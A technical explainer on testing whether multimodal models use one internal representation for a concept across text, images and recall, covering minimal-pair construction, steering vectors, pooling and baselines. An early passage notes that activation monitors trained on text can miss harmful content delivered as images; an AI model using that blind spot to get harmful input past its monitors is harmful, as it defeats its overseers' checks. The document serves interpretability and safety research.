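# Testing whether a model uses one representation for a concept across text, images and recall

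## What it means for a model to share a concept across text, images and recall

Multimodal language models process text and images with one network, so the same concept can reach them in several forms. In three separate conversations, a user might tell a model to think of a red car, show it a photograph of a red car, or ask what colour the car was in a photograph shown several messages earlier. The model may respond well each time, but its responses do not show whether it used the same internal state for red in all three conversations or separate mechanisms that produced the same words. To find out, researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes between input and output.

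Whether a model shares a concept across text and images matters in practice because developers build many tools for monitoring and controlling models from text alone. A monitor that reads activations for signs of a harmful request will miss a harmful picture if the picture produces different activations. *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge* (2025) reports that in Meta's LLaMA-3.2-11B-Vision, the layers that separate malicious from harmless text stay inactive when the malicious content arrives in an image. Interventions built from text sometimes also work on inputs that include images. In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers took the average activations for harmful texts that a model refused and subtracted those for risky image-text inputs that it failed to refuse. Adding the difference to the model's activations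 while it processed the risky inputs made it more likely to refuse them.

### How text and images enter the same network

A language model processes a sequence of tokens. A text token is a word or a piece of a word, and the model represents each token as a vector of several thousand numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between positions, and a second step transforms each position separately. Each step adds its result to the vector already at that position, and this running vector is called the residual stream. All the comparisons that follow use the residual stream at a particular layer and token position.

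The position matters because a token in these models can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) shows that when the image came first in the prompt, replacing the text with another of the same length left the activations at the image tokens identical to the last bit. An instruction to think of a red car, written below a photograph, therefore cannot affect the activations at the photograph's tokens. The last token of the prompt can draw on both the photograph and the instruction.

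Most vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and produce text, join two networks that started out separate. A vision encoder turns the image into a set of vectors, and an adapter converts these to the size the language model expects, so that they can enter its sequence as image tokens. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, built a particularly simple example from CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained on images with captions, and Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. They froze both networks and trained only a linear map between them, which placed 256 image tokens per picture at the start of the sequence. Although the language model had never processed an image and could not adapt to them, the combination performed comparably to LLaVA-v1-7B, an early VLM whose developers had trained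 the language model as well as the adapter.

Other designs leave more room for change. LLaVA-Next, which Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues study in *Line of Sight* (2025), has a two-layer adapter, and its developers also fine-tuned the language model on images. In either design, training rewards useful text about the picture but doesn't require the vector at an image token showing red to resemble the vector at the word "red". Researchers disagree about how deep in the network the two come to resemble each other. Venhoff's group put it at about layer 18 of 26, while *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) finds it as early as layer 1 for many concepts.

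A unified multimodal model also produces images. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, studied three such models: UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid. Each uses the same weights to predict the next token in a single stream of text and image tokens. UniAR's image tokens come from an encoder aligned with language, so they describe content, whereas those of Emu3.5 and Liquid are used to reconstruct pixels. Shared weights make a shared concept possible but don't guarantee it. Zeng and colleagues note that in earlier work on unified models, facts edited on the text side mostly failed to show up in generated images.

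### Concepts as directions

To find a direction for red, a researcher can feed a model pairs of sentences such as "a bus is blue" and "a bus is red", subtract the activations for blue from those for red, and average the differences over many pairs. Whatever the pairs have in common cancels, and the result points from blue towards red. Pairs of photographs yield a second vector in the same way. Either can serve as a steering vector, which a researcher adds to the residual stream while the model runs:

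h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation, v is the direction and α is the strength. A positive α should push the output towards red and a negative α towards blue.

The method assumes the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode meaningful concepts as directions in activation space. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) separates three properties that "linear" can refer to: a simple classifier can read the concept from the activations, moving the activations along the concept's direction changes the output, and an activation is a sum of such directions. Park and colleagues formalized the hypothesis in 2024. According to the summary in *From Weights to Activations* (2026), they defined a concept's direction on the output side, where it corresponds to reading the concept out, and on the input side, where it corresponds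 to steering, then connected the two definitions through a special inner product. The angle between two directions depends on the inner product used, so the ordinary cosine is one of several ways to compare them.

The hypothesis has known limits. Models store many concepts in overlapping directions (superposition). *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction estimated from limited examples can also capture whatever else varied with the concept. If most of the red cars in a set of photographs are sports cars, the vector for red will partly represent sports cars. Some concepts also do not fit a single line, and Rajaram and colleagues give the days of the week as an example. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) notes that the effects of adding a straight direction are less clear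 when the geometry is not straight. Colour may be another example, because if a model arranges hues in a ring, a vector from blue to red cuts across the ring.

### Four senses of "shared"

The statement that a model shares red between text and images can make any of four claims.

| Sense | What must hold | Usual measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Decodability | Text activations distinguish red from blue, and so do image activations | Accuracy of a simple classifier (a linear probe) in each modality |
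| Relations | Red stands to blue, orange and green in text as it does in images | Agreement between the two sets of similarities among concepts |
| Direction | The vector from blue to red points the same way in both modalities | Cosine similarity of the two vectors |
| Effect | Either vector moves the output towards red, in either modality | Steering with a vector from the other modality |

Decodability is the least demanding criterion. A probe is a classifier trained separately from the model, so it can succeed on information that the model never uses. Its success also doesn't show how the concepts relate to one another. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) used analogies to compare these relations in separate text and vision models. If king is to queen as man is to woman, for example, then queen minus king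 plus man should land near woman. The researchers assembled 15,455 analogies over 746 concepts and represented each concept in the vision models by the average over its images. The right answer was among the ten nearest concepts more than 75 percent of the time in every text model, but less than 45 percent of the time in every vision model. Part of that gap may reflect poor decodability rather than different relations, since the researchers suspect that photographs capture abstract concepts, countries and cities poorly.

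In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied emotion concepts within single VLMs. They derived vectors for six emotions from stories and from several collections of images. With one collection of faces, RAF-DB, disgust moved closer to happiness and fear closer to anger, and the correspondence with text weakened. They interpret this as a change in the relations among emotions rather than a loss of emotion information. Other images did not produce this change, so a mismatch between text and images can come from the choice of pictures as well as from the model.

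Relations can agree while directions differ, because rotating a whole set of vectors can change where each one points but leaves every angle within the set unchanged. Conversely, Gideoni and colleagues prove that if two sets have identical similarities among their members, a linear map carries one set onto the other. The emotion vectors come close to this situation. Matching vectors from text and images pointed in mostly different directions, with cosines of only 0.15 to 0.31 (angles of 81 to 72 degrees). Xing and colleagues then fitted a rotation (allowing reflections) on five emotions and applied it to the sixth. For every image collection except RAF-DB, the cosine for the held-out emotion was between 0.29 and 0.53, and all 27 comparisons passed their test against shuffled pairings, so the relations carry over in part.

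A concept can have similar directions in text and images even when the activations for the two modalities occupy separate regions. Zeng and colleagues averaged the activations for each emotion in the middle layers of UniAR. The average for happy images was over ten times as far from the average for happy sentences as from the average for sad images. Yet the vector from sad to happy in images had a cosine of 0.47 with the corresponding vector in text, while cosines between random directions stay within about 0.03 of zero.

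A similar direction may still do nothing. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, computed text and image directions for 150 objects in Gemma-3-27B, a VLM with 62 layers, and checked whether the text direction nearest to each image direction belonged to the same object. It did for 4 percent of objects at layer 13, 33 percent at layer 37 and 67 percent at layer 53, against a chance rate of 0.7 percent. Yet text directions added at the image tokens never made the model report the object, at any layer or strength that the researchers tried. Image directions worked there from layer 5 to layer 21 and had no effect at layers 29 and 37. A further experiment suggests why: the text positions take up what they need from the image before about layer 25, and a change to the image tokens after that goes unread. (A nearest match is also weaker than a high cosine.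 It means only that the other 149 directions lie further away.)

Vectors can also point in different directions and still have similar effects. In Emu3.5, text and image vectors for the same concept are close to perpendicular, except for colour, where the cosine is still at most 0.24. Yet text vectors steered the images the model generated, on average slightly better than image vectors did. Zeng and colleagues attribute that advantage mainly to weak image vectors, so the comparison overstates how well text vectors work, but they do transfer to images. Later layers can evidently turn different directions into the same output. A test of sharing therefore has to measure both direction and effect, because neither can be inferred from the other.

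### Instruction, image and recall

Text and image are forms of input. The test must also specify how the input evokes the concept, so it uses three conditions.

In the instruction condition, the prompt names the concept and asks the model to think of it, but no picture shows it. A direction for red might therefore reflect only the mention of the word. To address this, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues had the model write the same sentence about a picture when told to imagine an object, when told not to think about it, and when given no instruction. Both instructions mention the object. It is an open question whether such an instruction evokes anything picture-like. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) compares VLMs with text-only models from the same families on code that draws images, and measures how well each model's representation of the code matches a vision encoder's representation of the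 resulting picture. The VLMs show no closer match, despite their training on images.

In the image condition, a picture displays the concept and the text does not name it.

In the recall condition, the model has to retrieve the concept from the context or from its weights, because neither the current question nor a picture attached to it supplies it. The model recalls from the context when, for example, the user asks about the car in an earlier photograph. The activations at that photograph's tokens remain available to attention, so the model can in effect look at the image again. The test examines whether red appears at the later tokens, where the model forms its answer. Recall from the weights draws on facts learned in training. Testing it requires an object with a usual colour, such as a banana, because cars have none.

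In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) removed visible colour from images to test what vision encoders had learned about objects' usual colours. They converted pictures of 708 kinds of object to greyscale, evened out the brightness, and trained probes to predict each object's usual colour from the encoders' activations. They then tested the probes on kinds of object absent from the probes' training data. With DINOv2-B, an encoder trained without captions, accuracy reached 43.8 percent, against about 14 percent for always guessing the most common colour. An ordinary photograph of a banana can therefore activate a network's representation of yellow both through the pixels and through what the network has learned about bananas. To isolate the effect of visible colour, a test needs images of objects that could as easily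 have been another colour.

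## Building inputs that differ only in colour, pose or another single attribute

A vector for red comes from subtracting activations, so anything else that differs between the two members of a pair can end up in it. The difference between the activations for pair number i has three parts:

dᵢ = v + u + eᵢ

Here v is the effect of the colour, u is the effect of everything else that changes in the same way in every pair, and eᵢ is the effect of whatever changes differently from pair to pair. If the eᵢ are independent and average to zero, their contribution shrinks with the number of pairs N in proportion to 1/√N, so averaging over 100 pairs cuts it to about a tenth. Averaging does not reduce u, so if every red car has slightly sharper edges than its blue counterpart, the vector will point partly towards sharp edges however many cars the researcher uses. Designing good pairs therefore mostly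 means finding and removing consistent side effects.

Zeng and colleagues describe how to build both text and image pairs in enough detail to copy. They built 100 text pairs and 100 image pairs for each of eight concepts: emotion (sad or happy), age, cleanness, chaos (peaceful or chaotic), size, depth (far or near), left or right position, and colour (blue or red). Pose appears in their instructions only as something that an edit must preserve.

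### Sentences

For the text pairs, Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash generated 100 suitable subjects for each concept. The researchers put each subject into the template "a {subject} is {pole}" once with each value of the attribute, which gave pairs such as "a chef is sad" and "a chef is happy". Each subject has to be able to take either value, so the colour pairs use things like hoodies, buses and chairs, and describe people as "dressed in" red or blue. The sentences have no full stop, so the last token is part of the attribute.

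A token's activation depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the activations for the two sentences differ only at the last token. The researcher records the activation there.

The template's ordinary colour pairs all swap "blue" for "red", so u also includes anything peculiar to those two words, such as how common they are or the use of "blue" for sadness. Averaging over more subjects doesn't remove these effects. A researcher could vary the words (scarlet and crimson against navy and azure), or mention the colour earlier and take the activation at a neutral last word, as in "the red bus has stopped", though the activation may encode the colour more weakly there. The depth pairs also differ in length, because "far away" is two words and "nearby" is one.

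Some attributes, such as language, are properties of a whole sentence and cannot be confined to its final word. To contrast English with French, Zeng and colleagues therefore used 100 sentences with their translations and averaged the activations over all the tokens.

### Pictures

Minimal pairs are harder to make with images than with text. Changing one word in a sentence leaves the others intact, but an image-editing model may redraw the entire picture, including parts it was instructed to leave alone. Zeng and colleagues give the difficulty of making such image pairs as one reason why this method is less common in vision than in language.

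Their image pairs began as 100 short scene descriptions per concept, again written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image generated a baseline picture from each description, then edited it twice, once towards each pole. It often failed at edits to size, depth and left-right position, so the researchers used Gemini 3 Pro Image and Reve for those attributes. In the colour edits, the model had to repaint, re-dye or remake the subject's main surfaces in a saturated red or blue, while keeping its shape, material, placement and scale, as well as the background, framing, camera and lighting. In the emotion edits, only the facial expression could change. The researchers inspected every pair by hand and redid the failed edits, fewer than 5 percent of the total, with a revised instruction or a stronger model.

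An editing model can leave traces all over a picture, such as smoother textures or a shift in contrast. If the red picture in every pair were an edit and the blue one an original, these traces would become part of u. Editing the baseline in both directions cancels most of them. They cancel fully only if the two edits are equally heavy, which is plausible for turning a white car red or blue. It is less certain for age, where one edit turns the person into a child or young teenager and the other into someone in their 70s or 80s.

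*Bears, all bears, and some bears* (2026), a study of inductive inference in language models, uses the more obvious way to make a pair. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash Image generate a picture in which all the objects had the same colour, then add some objects in a different colour. Because only the second picture is edited, a vector computed from such pairs would partly reflect the difference between unedited and edited pictures.

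The eight concepts also differ in how much besides the concept itself must change between the two images in a pair. In the depth edits, the near version enlarges the subject until it fills most of the frame, and the far version shrinks it to a tiny part. In the size edits, the subject becomes either a giant that reaches towards the top of the frame or an object a few centimetres long. Both edits therefore change how much of the picture the subject covers, although "large" and "nearby" mean different things. The chaotic version of a scene may contain scattered objects and crowds that the peaceful version lacks. Zeng and colleagues included cleanness and chaos partly because each can be expressed in one word in text but is spread over many objects in a picture.

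The researchers also tried to build pairs for attributes that belong mainly to vision. For motion blur they applied a directional blur to an image, and for resolution they reduced it to 48 × 48 pixels, so neither needed an editing model. For camera height they edited one baseline in two directions. All three gave usable pairs, and the resulting vectors changed generated images as intended, although the one for camera height barely affected text. Two other attributes failed before there was any vector to test. When the editing model had to turn renderings into photographs or the reverse, it either changed nothing or merely drained the colour. When it had to turn an onlooker's view into a participant's view, only one pair in twelve was usable. Zeng and colleagues conclude that mechanical operations and small camera moves suit minimal pairs, and that changes which require the model to reimagine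 the whole scene do not. (Usable pairs don't guarantee a usable vector. The left-right pairs passed inspection, but their vectors failed to steer in most settings.)

For colour, a short program can replace the editing model. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) used 64 photographs that each showed two objects in non-overlapping boxes. Within a box, the program always selected the largest connected patch of one colour. It changed the patch's hue to red or blue and left its saturation, its value (brightness) and all other pixels untouched. Recolouring each object in turn gave 128 edits. For each edit, the model answered one question about the recoloured object and another about the unchanged object. The second answer was a check on whether the edit had effects beyond its target. The researchers selected and reviewed the photographs without looking at the model's responses,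 so they could not favour pictures that gave good results.

Recolouring by program has its own problems. A program that recolours the largest patch of one colour can miss part of the object, turning a car's doors red but leaving its shaded bonnet the old colour. A segmentation mask, which marks the pixels that belong to an object, avoids this. *Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) used such masks to shift the hue of objects while keeping their texture and shading. Changing the hue also has almost no effect on white, grey or black surfaces. And two colours with the same value can differ in how bright they look. A saturated blue, for example, looks darker than a saturated red. Unless the researcher corrects for this, brightness becomes part of u.

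Drawing the pictures from scratch avoids editing. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, generated images of a single coloured shape in varying positions, averaged the activations for each of six colours, and removed what all the averages had in common. The design has no pairs, so it relies on every colour appearing with the same range of shapes and positions, which leaves colour as the only consistent difference between the averages. Coloured shapes are very different from photographs, but the resulting directions carried over to some extent. The researchers could use them to make the VLM Qwen2.5-VL describe a photograph of a red rose as blue.

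### Checking the pairs

The two inputs in a minimal pair must differ in the chosen attribute and in nothing else. Zeng and colleagues judged this by eye and give no numerical score for how minimal their pairs are. People are good at noticing a different face or a missing lamp, but they are much less likely to notice a slight shift in contrast that recurs in 100 pairs. Because the shift recurs, averaging over the pairs does not remove it.

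Checking whether the attribute has changed is the easier of the two checks to automate. The scoring rule from *CompoSET* (2026), a benchmark of human-reviewed image pairs that differ by a single edit, can be used for this. Each picture has a caption, and a separate image-text model scores the similarity of all four picture-caption combinations. A pair passes if both correct combinations score higher than both incorrect ones. Random scores would pass one time in six, so a single pass is weak evidence, and the pass rate over the whole set is more informative. The benchmark exists to test such image-text models, which make mistakes, so a failed pair is worth rechecking before the researcher discards it. The scoring model should also be unrelated to the vision encoder of the model under test. Otherwise the researcher would be selecting pictures that this encoder already matches well with words,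 which could inflate the similarity that the experiment measures.

To check whether anything else has changed, a researcher can mask the subject and compare the remaining pixels. Generated edits will rarely match exactly, so a perceptual measure is more informative than a count of changed pixels. Zeng and colleagues used one such measure, DreamSim, to score images from their steered models, and it could also compare the backgrounds of a pair.

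Researchers can also test directly for editing traces by giving the editing model an instruction unrelated to the concept. Subtracting the activations for the original images from those for the edited ones gives a direction for "this picture is an edit". If the vector for red has a substantial cosine similarity with that direction, the images on one side of the colour pairs were probably edited more than those on the other.

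### Colour compared with pose

Colour is close to an ideal attribute to vary because a careful edit leaves the car's outline intact, so every image token covers the same part of the same object in both pictures. Changing a person from standing to sitting lowers the head, folds the legs, hides part of the chair and uncovers some of the wall, so the same token may show a shoulder in one picture and wallpaper in the other. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) lists sitting or standing among its global edits, along with season and time of day, because such edits usually require coherent changes in several parts of the picture.

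Interpretability studies built on pairs of body poses are hard to find, so the most useful guidance comes from research on image editing. In *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (2026), an instruction for a pose or action names the subject, its current action and the new one. The new pose must be recognisable in a single frame, which excludes edits such as "start walking". It must also suit the species. For example, a dog can be told to lie down, but not to stand up when it is already on four legs. An automatic scorer then checks that the right subject has changed, that the action is visible, and that the subject is still recognisable as the same individual. These checks do not cover the background, facial expression or camera, which must also stay the same in a minimal pair.

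The same guidelines rule out any edit towards a pose that the subject already has, so the baseline for a minimal pair should show a third pose. For a pair that compares a woman standing with the same woman sitting, the baseline could show her kneeling. If it showed her standing, the edit towards standing would change nothing, and only the sitting picture would contain editing traces. Likewise, the baseline for a pair of red and blue cars should show the car in a third colour.

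The seat also needs to be controlled, because if chairs appear only in the sitting pictures, the vector will partly represent chairs. Both versions should therefore contain the same seat, left empty when the person stands, and the kind of seat should vary across pairs, with stools, steps and low walls as well as chairs. A high stool also keeps the head at nearly the same height in both poses. Mood and activity are harder to keep constant, since a seated person may look relaxed or bored and a standing person may look about to leave. Fixing the expression and the position of the hands helps, and varying the scenes turns part of the remaining difference into eᵢ.

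The following instructions apply these points to one pair of each kind.

| | Colour | Pose |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | A green car in an empty car park | A woman kneeling beside an empty high stool |
| First edit | "Repaint the car's bodywork bright red. Leave its shape, its position and the rest of the picture as they are." | "Make the woman sit on the stool instead of kneeling. Leave her face, clothes, expression and the room as they are." |
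| Second edit | The same, with "bright blue" | "Make the woman stand beside the stool instead of kneeling", with the same restrictions |
| Has the attribute changed? | The whole bodywork has the new colour, and the windows and tyres do not | Her weight is clearly on the stool or on her feet |
| Has anything else changed? | The outlines of the two cars coincide, and the backgrounds match | Same woman, clothes and expression; same objects in the room; same camera position |
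| What is likely to remain | Brightness, and reflections of the car on the ground | Which parts of the scene she hides, and what she seems to be doing |

Text pairs for pose can be ambiguous because English uses "sitting" and "standing" for location as well as posture. For example, a cup sits on a table, and a statue of a seated king stands in a square. Restricting the subjects to people, as in "a chef is sitting" and "a chef is standing", avoids most of the ambiguity.

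In the image condition, any text accompanying the pictures must be the same for both members of a pair. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked "What is in this image?" when computing their image vectors. A question about the car's colour would also name no particular colour, but it would prepare the model to answer with a colour word, and that shared answer could make vectors from different conditions look alike.

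### Instructions to imagine

If a researcher tells a model to imagine a red car and lets it write freely, it will probably write about a red car. Any vector for red in its activations could then come from the words it wrote. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues ruled this out by using a fixed sentence, "This is a photo of a Y", where Y was the object in the picture. The instruction to imagine something, or not to think about it, concerned a different object, X. They averaged over the sentence's tokens and measured how far the instruction had moved the activations towards the direction for X. They made the same measurement for an unrelated object, Z, because an instruction might push the activations towards objects in general.

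Their experiment concerned whole objects, but it adapts readily to a single attribute. The prompts would come in pairs: "imagine a red car" and "imagine a blue car", then "do not think about a red car" and "do not think about a blue car". The sentence that the model writes, and any picture in view, should contain no red or blue and nothing with a usual colour. ("This is a photo of a banana" would be a poor choice for a study of yellow.) The effect of imagining, as distinct from mentioning, is a difference between two differences:

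(imagine red − imagine blue) − (do not think of red − do not think of blue)

Each term is the average activation over the neutral sentence. Because both brackets contain the same colour words, the effect of reading them should cancel. The subtraction may remove too much, since a model told not to think of red may represent red anyway, as people tend to. The trials without an instruction show how far each other condition differs from the model's normal state. For pose, the prompts would contrast a person sitting with a person standing, and the picture should contain no people.

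### Recall without re-reading

Suppose a user shows the model a red car, chats about the weather and then asks what colour the car was. The model can look at the picture again, so it can answer correctly without remembering anything, and a vector for red from this trial would mostly repeat the measurement from the image condition. A recall test has to prevent the model from looking at the picture again while still leaving it some information to recall.

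Deleting the picture is simple but usually removes too much. If the researcher deletes it and reruns the rest of the conversation, the model computes its activations for the chat about the weather without the picture, and no information about the colour remains unless the text mentions it. If the model had earlier replied "what a nice red car", it can read the word "red", and the trial becomes a text condition.

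Blocking attention is more precise. A model stores vectors for each token, which later tokens use when they attend to it. A researcher can let the model process the picture and the chat normally, then stop the question and answer tokens from attending to the image tokens. The question and answer tokens can still use whatever the chat tokens took from the picture. The chat must not name the colour, for the same reason as before.

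Blocking the picture puts the model in a situation it never met in training. The picture was always available there, so the model did not need to store the car's colour in its representation of a remark about the weather. If it fails to answer, it may not have stored the colour at all, so the failure is weak evidence about whether red has a shared direction. The researcher should first establish that the model names the right colour more often than chance, which is half the time when the only options are red and blue. It also helps to apply the same block to an irrelevant picture in a conversation that states the colour in words. If the answers get worse there too, the block is disrupting the model in ways unrelated to recall.

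Replacing the picture's activations disrupts the model less than blocking them, because the sequence keeps its full length and the model still has an image to attend to. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues replaced them to find the depth at which a visible object interferes with the model's reports about a concept they had injected. From a chosen layer onwards, they overwrote the activations at all 256 image tokens with those for a plain grey image. The prompts had the same layout, so each token had an exact counterpart.

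Their version would not be enough to test recall, because it only restricts the layers in which text tokens can attend to the image. The question's tokens could still attend to it in all the earlier layers. A recall test would have to replace the image tokens' stored vectors in every layer, after the chat and before the question.

Relying on trained knowledge avoids the problem, because there is no earlier picture to read. Golovanevsky and colleagues found objects with a well-established colour partly through a survey in which people listed the attributes of common objects. They kept an object if at least 30 percent of respondents named a particular colour for it. The trial should not show a picture of the object, because what the model sees often overrides the colour it has learned.

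When a model has to recall an object's colour from training, the researcher usually cannot change the colour without changing the object. Strawberries are red, so a blue example requires another fruit, such as the blueberry, which also differs in size, taste and botany. Using many objects and matching them by kind, fruit with fruit and bird with bird, reduces this problem, although few foods are blue. Some objects allow a closer contrast. A ripe tomato is red and an unripe one is green, and the top lamp of an ordinary traffic light is red while the bottom one is green. These pairs differ in ripeness or position rather than in object, and combining them with the pairs of different objects keeps either kind of difference from dominating the average.

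Few things other than famous statues have a pose that everyone knows. Rodin's *Thinker* sits and Michelangelo's *David* stands, but they also differ in sculptor, century and material. A blocked or replaced picture is therefore probably the better option for pose, even though it is artificial.

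## Turning the pairs into steering vectors and measuring their reliability

At a given layer, each pair supplies two activations: h⁺ for the red input and h⁻ for the blue one. The steering vector s is the average difference over all N pairs:

s = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

If each difference is v + u + eᵢ, as before, then s is v + u plus the average of the eᵢ.

Zeng and colleagues then divide s by its length, ŝ = s/‖s‖, so that a given steering strength adds a vector of the same size at every layer and for every concept. Otherwise the size would vary widely. In Gemma-3-27B, for example, the average length of Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues' text vectors grew from 289 at layer 21 to 5,784 at layer 41. The division doesn't affect comparisons of direction, because cosine similarity ignores length. The original length is still worth recording because a model that barely distinguishes red from blue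 gives a short s that is mostly noise, and after the division that s has the same length as any other.

The average of the differences equals the difference between the averages, so shuffling which red picture goes with which blue one leaves s unchanged. Matching the inputs still matters because it puts the same subjects and scenes into both averages. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that the pairing does affect the cosine between each pair's difference and s. These cosines show how well s represents the individual pairs, so a researcher should keep the individual differences as well as s.

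### Why the gap between text and images cancels

Text and image activations often lie far apart, yet the steering vectors computed from them can be identical. Suppose that each activation is the sum of an offset b that all inputs of one modality share, a contribution cᵢ from the subject and scene, and a contribution a from the colour:

hᵢ(red) = b + cᵢ + a(red)

hᵢ(blue) = b + cᵢ + a(blue)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves a(red) − a(blue). Pictures have a different offset, b′, which also cancels. If the colours contribute the same amounts in both modalities, the two steering vectors are the same, no matter how far b is from b′.

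For example, suppose each activation has two numbers. The text activations are (10, 0) for blue and (10, 2) for red, and the image activations are (0, 10) for blue and (0, 12) for red. The red sentence and the red picture have a cosine similarity of only 0.20, while the red and blue sentences have one of 0.98. But subtracting blue from red gives (0, 2) for both text and images, so the two steering vectors have a cosine similarity of 1.

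Subtraction cancels only an added constant. If the model stores image content in a rotated form, the resulting vectors will still be rotated. The researcher should subtract first and normalise afterwards, because rescaling every activation to length 1 before subtracting would turn both pictures in the example into (0, 1) and erase the difference between them.

### Which activations to average

The formula takes one activation per input, but a sentence has several tokens and an image has hundreds. For text, the usual choices are the last token or the tokens of the word for the concept.

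In early layers, the last token may not yet have received the relevant information from earlier tokens, and in late layers much of its activation concerns the word the model is about to produce. Zeng and colleagues avoid the early problem by ending each sentence with the attribute. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* avoids it by averaging over the tokens of the concept word, because it studies early layers. But in "a red car", the activation at "red" contains nothing about the car, and in the first few layers it may represent the word more than the colour.

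For images, the general form is a weighted average:

h = Σⱼ wⱼpⱼ

Here pⱼ is the activation at image token j, and the weights wⱼ add up to 1. Zeng et al. and Khezresmaeilzadeh et al. both weight all image tokens equally. If a car covers 64 of 256 tokens, this average contains a quarter of the colour difference at the car's tokens, along with any changes the edit made to the background. Dividing by the vector's length restores its size but also enlarges the background's contribution.

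A plain average also ignores the order of the tokens, but it may retain some information about location because activations at image tokens can encode position as well as the patch they cover. If they encoded only the patch, moving a car from left to right would leave the average unchanged. The image vector for left and right steered UniAR's pictures with moderate success, so the average must have retained some information about location. The image vector failed in the other two models, but pooling cannot be the only reason, because the text vectors for left and right involve no pooling and worked little better. Averaging probably loses more information about pose than about colour, but less than about location. A bent knee is visible within a few patches, but sitting also depends on how the legs, torso and seat are arranged.

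Giving more weight to the relevant patches reduces the dilution. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, a token's weight increases with its similarity to the concept's text vector and its closeness to the centre of the image. At the sharpest setting, if two tokens are equally central and one has a cosine similarity 0.01 higher, it gets about seven times the weight. With a plain average, the share of images synthesised at layer 1 that showed a recognisable animal fell from over 50 percent to 35 percent, though it changed little at other layers.

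These weights suited that study because an independent model judged the resulting images. But they would bias a comparison of text and image vectors, because they select the image tokens that already resemble the text vector. Even among 256 random directions, the best match to the text vector would be nearly three standard deviations above the average by chance. A mask of the car's pixels gives the same benefit without using the text vector. For pose, the researcher should use one mask for both pictures, covering every area the person occupies in either.

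Another option is to use the activation at the last token of the prompt, where attention can gather information from across the image patches. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues recorded this activation, after the picture and the question, as well as the average over the image tokens. It is a sensible second measurement for pose and left-right because it can include information about the arrangement of a scene. It also makes comparisons with recall easier, since in both conditions the activation comes from a text token just before the answer. However, it captures only the information the model has moved to the last token by the layer being measured, and the wording of the question can affect what that is.

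### Baselines, probes and sparse autoencoders

Many concepts, such as Jupiter, have no natural opposite in the way that red has blue. For these, Jack Lindsey introduced a simpler method in 2025, in a study of whether language models can detect concepts that researchers inject into their activations. The method takes the activation for one word and subtracts the average activation for a set of unrelated words. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues apply it to the last token of the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept, with 50 baseline words. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* uses 100 baseline words, including "gondola" and "knowledge".

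Subtracting the baseline removes the modality's offset and the effect of the prompt template, but not what red has in common with other colours. The baseline words are also nouns, so a vector for "red" would partly represent being an adjective, which has no equivalent in a picture. This would make the text vectors for red and blue look alike and could make both look less like their image counterparts. The paired method removes these shared parts, but it represents both colours with a single vector from blue to red, which cannot show whether text and images share a direction for red but not for blue. Subtracting the baseline from each colour separately gives two vectors that can show this, and the difference between them is still a red-blue contrast because the baseline cancels.

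The image baseline also affects what the vector contains. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* subtracts the average activation for a uniform grey image, so the vector still contains everything that photographs share, such as edges and texture. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues subtract the average over all 150 of their concept images, which removes what those images have in common.

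Baseline-subtracted vectors can still vary mainly along dimensions unrelated to the concept of interest. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) computed them for 500 concepts in Gemma-3-27B and found that a single axis accounted for 18.4 percent of the variance among them, compared with 0.2 percent if the variance were spread evenly across the 499 possible axes. Words such as "facts" and "knowledge" lie towards one end of a direction nearly identical to this axis, and "confused" and "ambiguous" towards the other, so the researchers suggest that the direction tracks something like confidence. Two unrelated concepts would appear similar if both lay near the same end.

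A poorly chosen baseline can hide differences between concepts that the model does represent. Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, computed emotion vectors in Moshi, a model that listens and speaks at the same time, by subtracting the average activation for neutral recordings. The vectors for angry and happy had a cosine of 0.69 at layer 24. When Kuli added the angry vector, a classifier gave the resulting speech an average probability of 0.33 for happy and 0.18 for angry. Yet a trained probe could tell angry, happy and surprised recordings apart at that layer with 68 percent accuracy, against 33 percent for guessing. The vectors mostly captured what separates all three emotions from neutral speech.

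Kuli tried to repair the vectors by removing the direction they shared. Removing half of it raised the angry score from 0.18 to 0.29, but removing all of it lowered the score to 0.02, and surprise got worse in both cases. Choosing a contrast that excludes the shared direction from the start, such as angry against happy, may work better.

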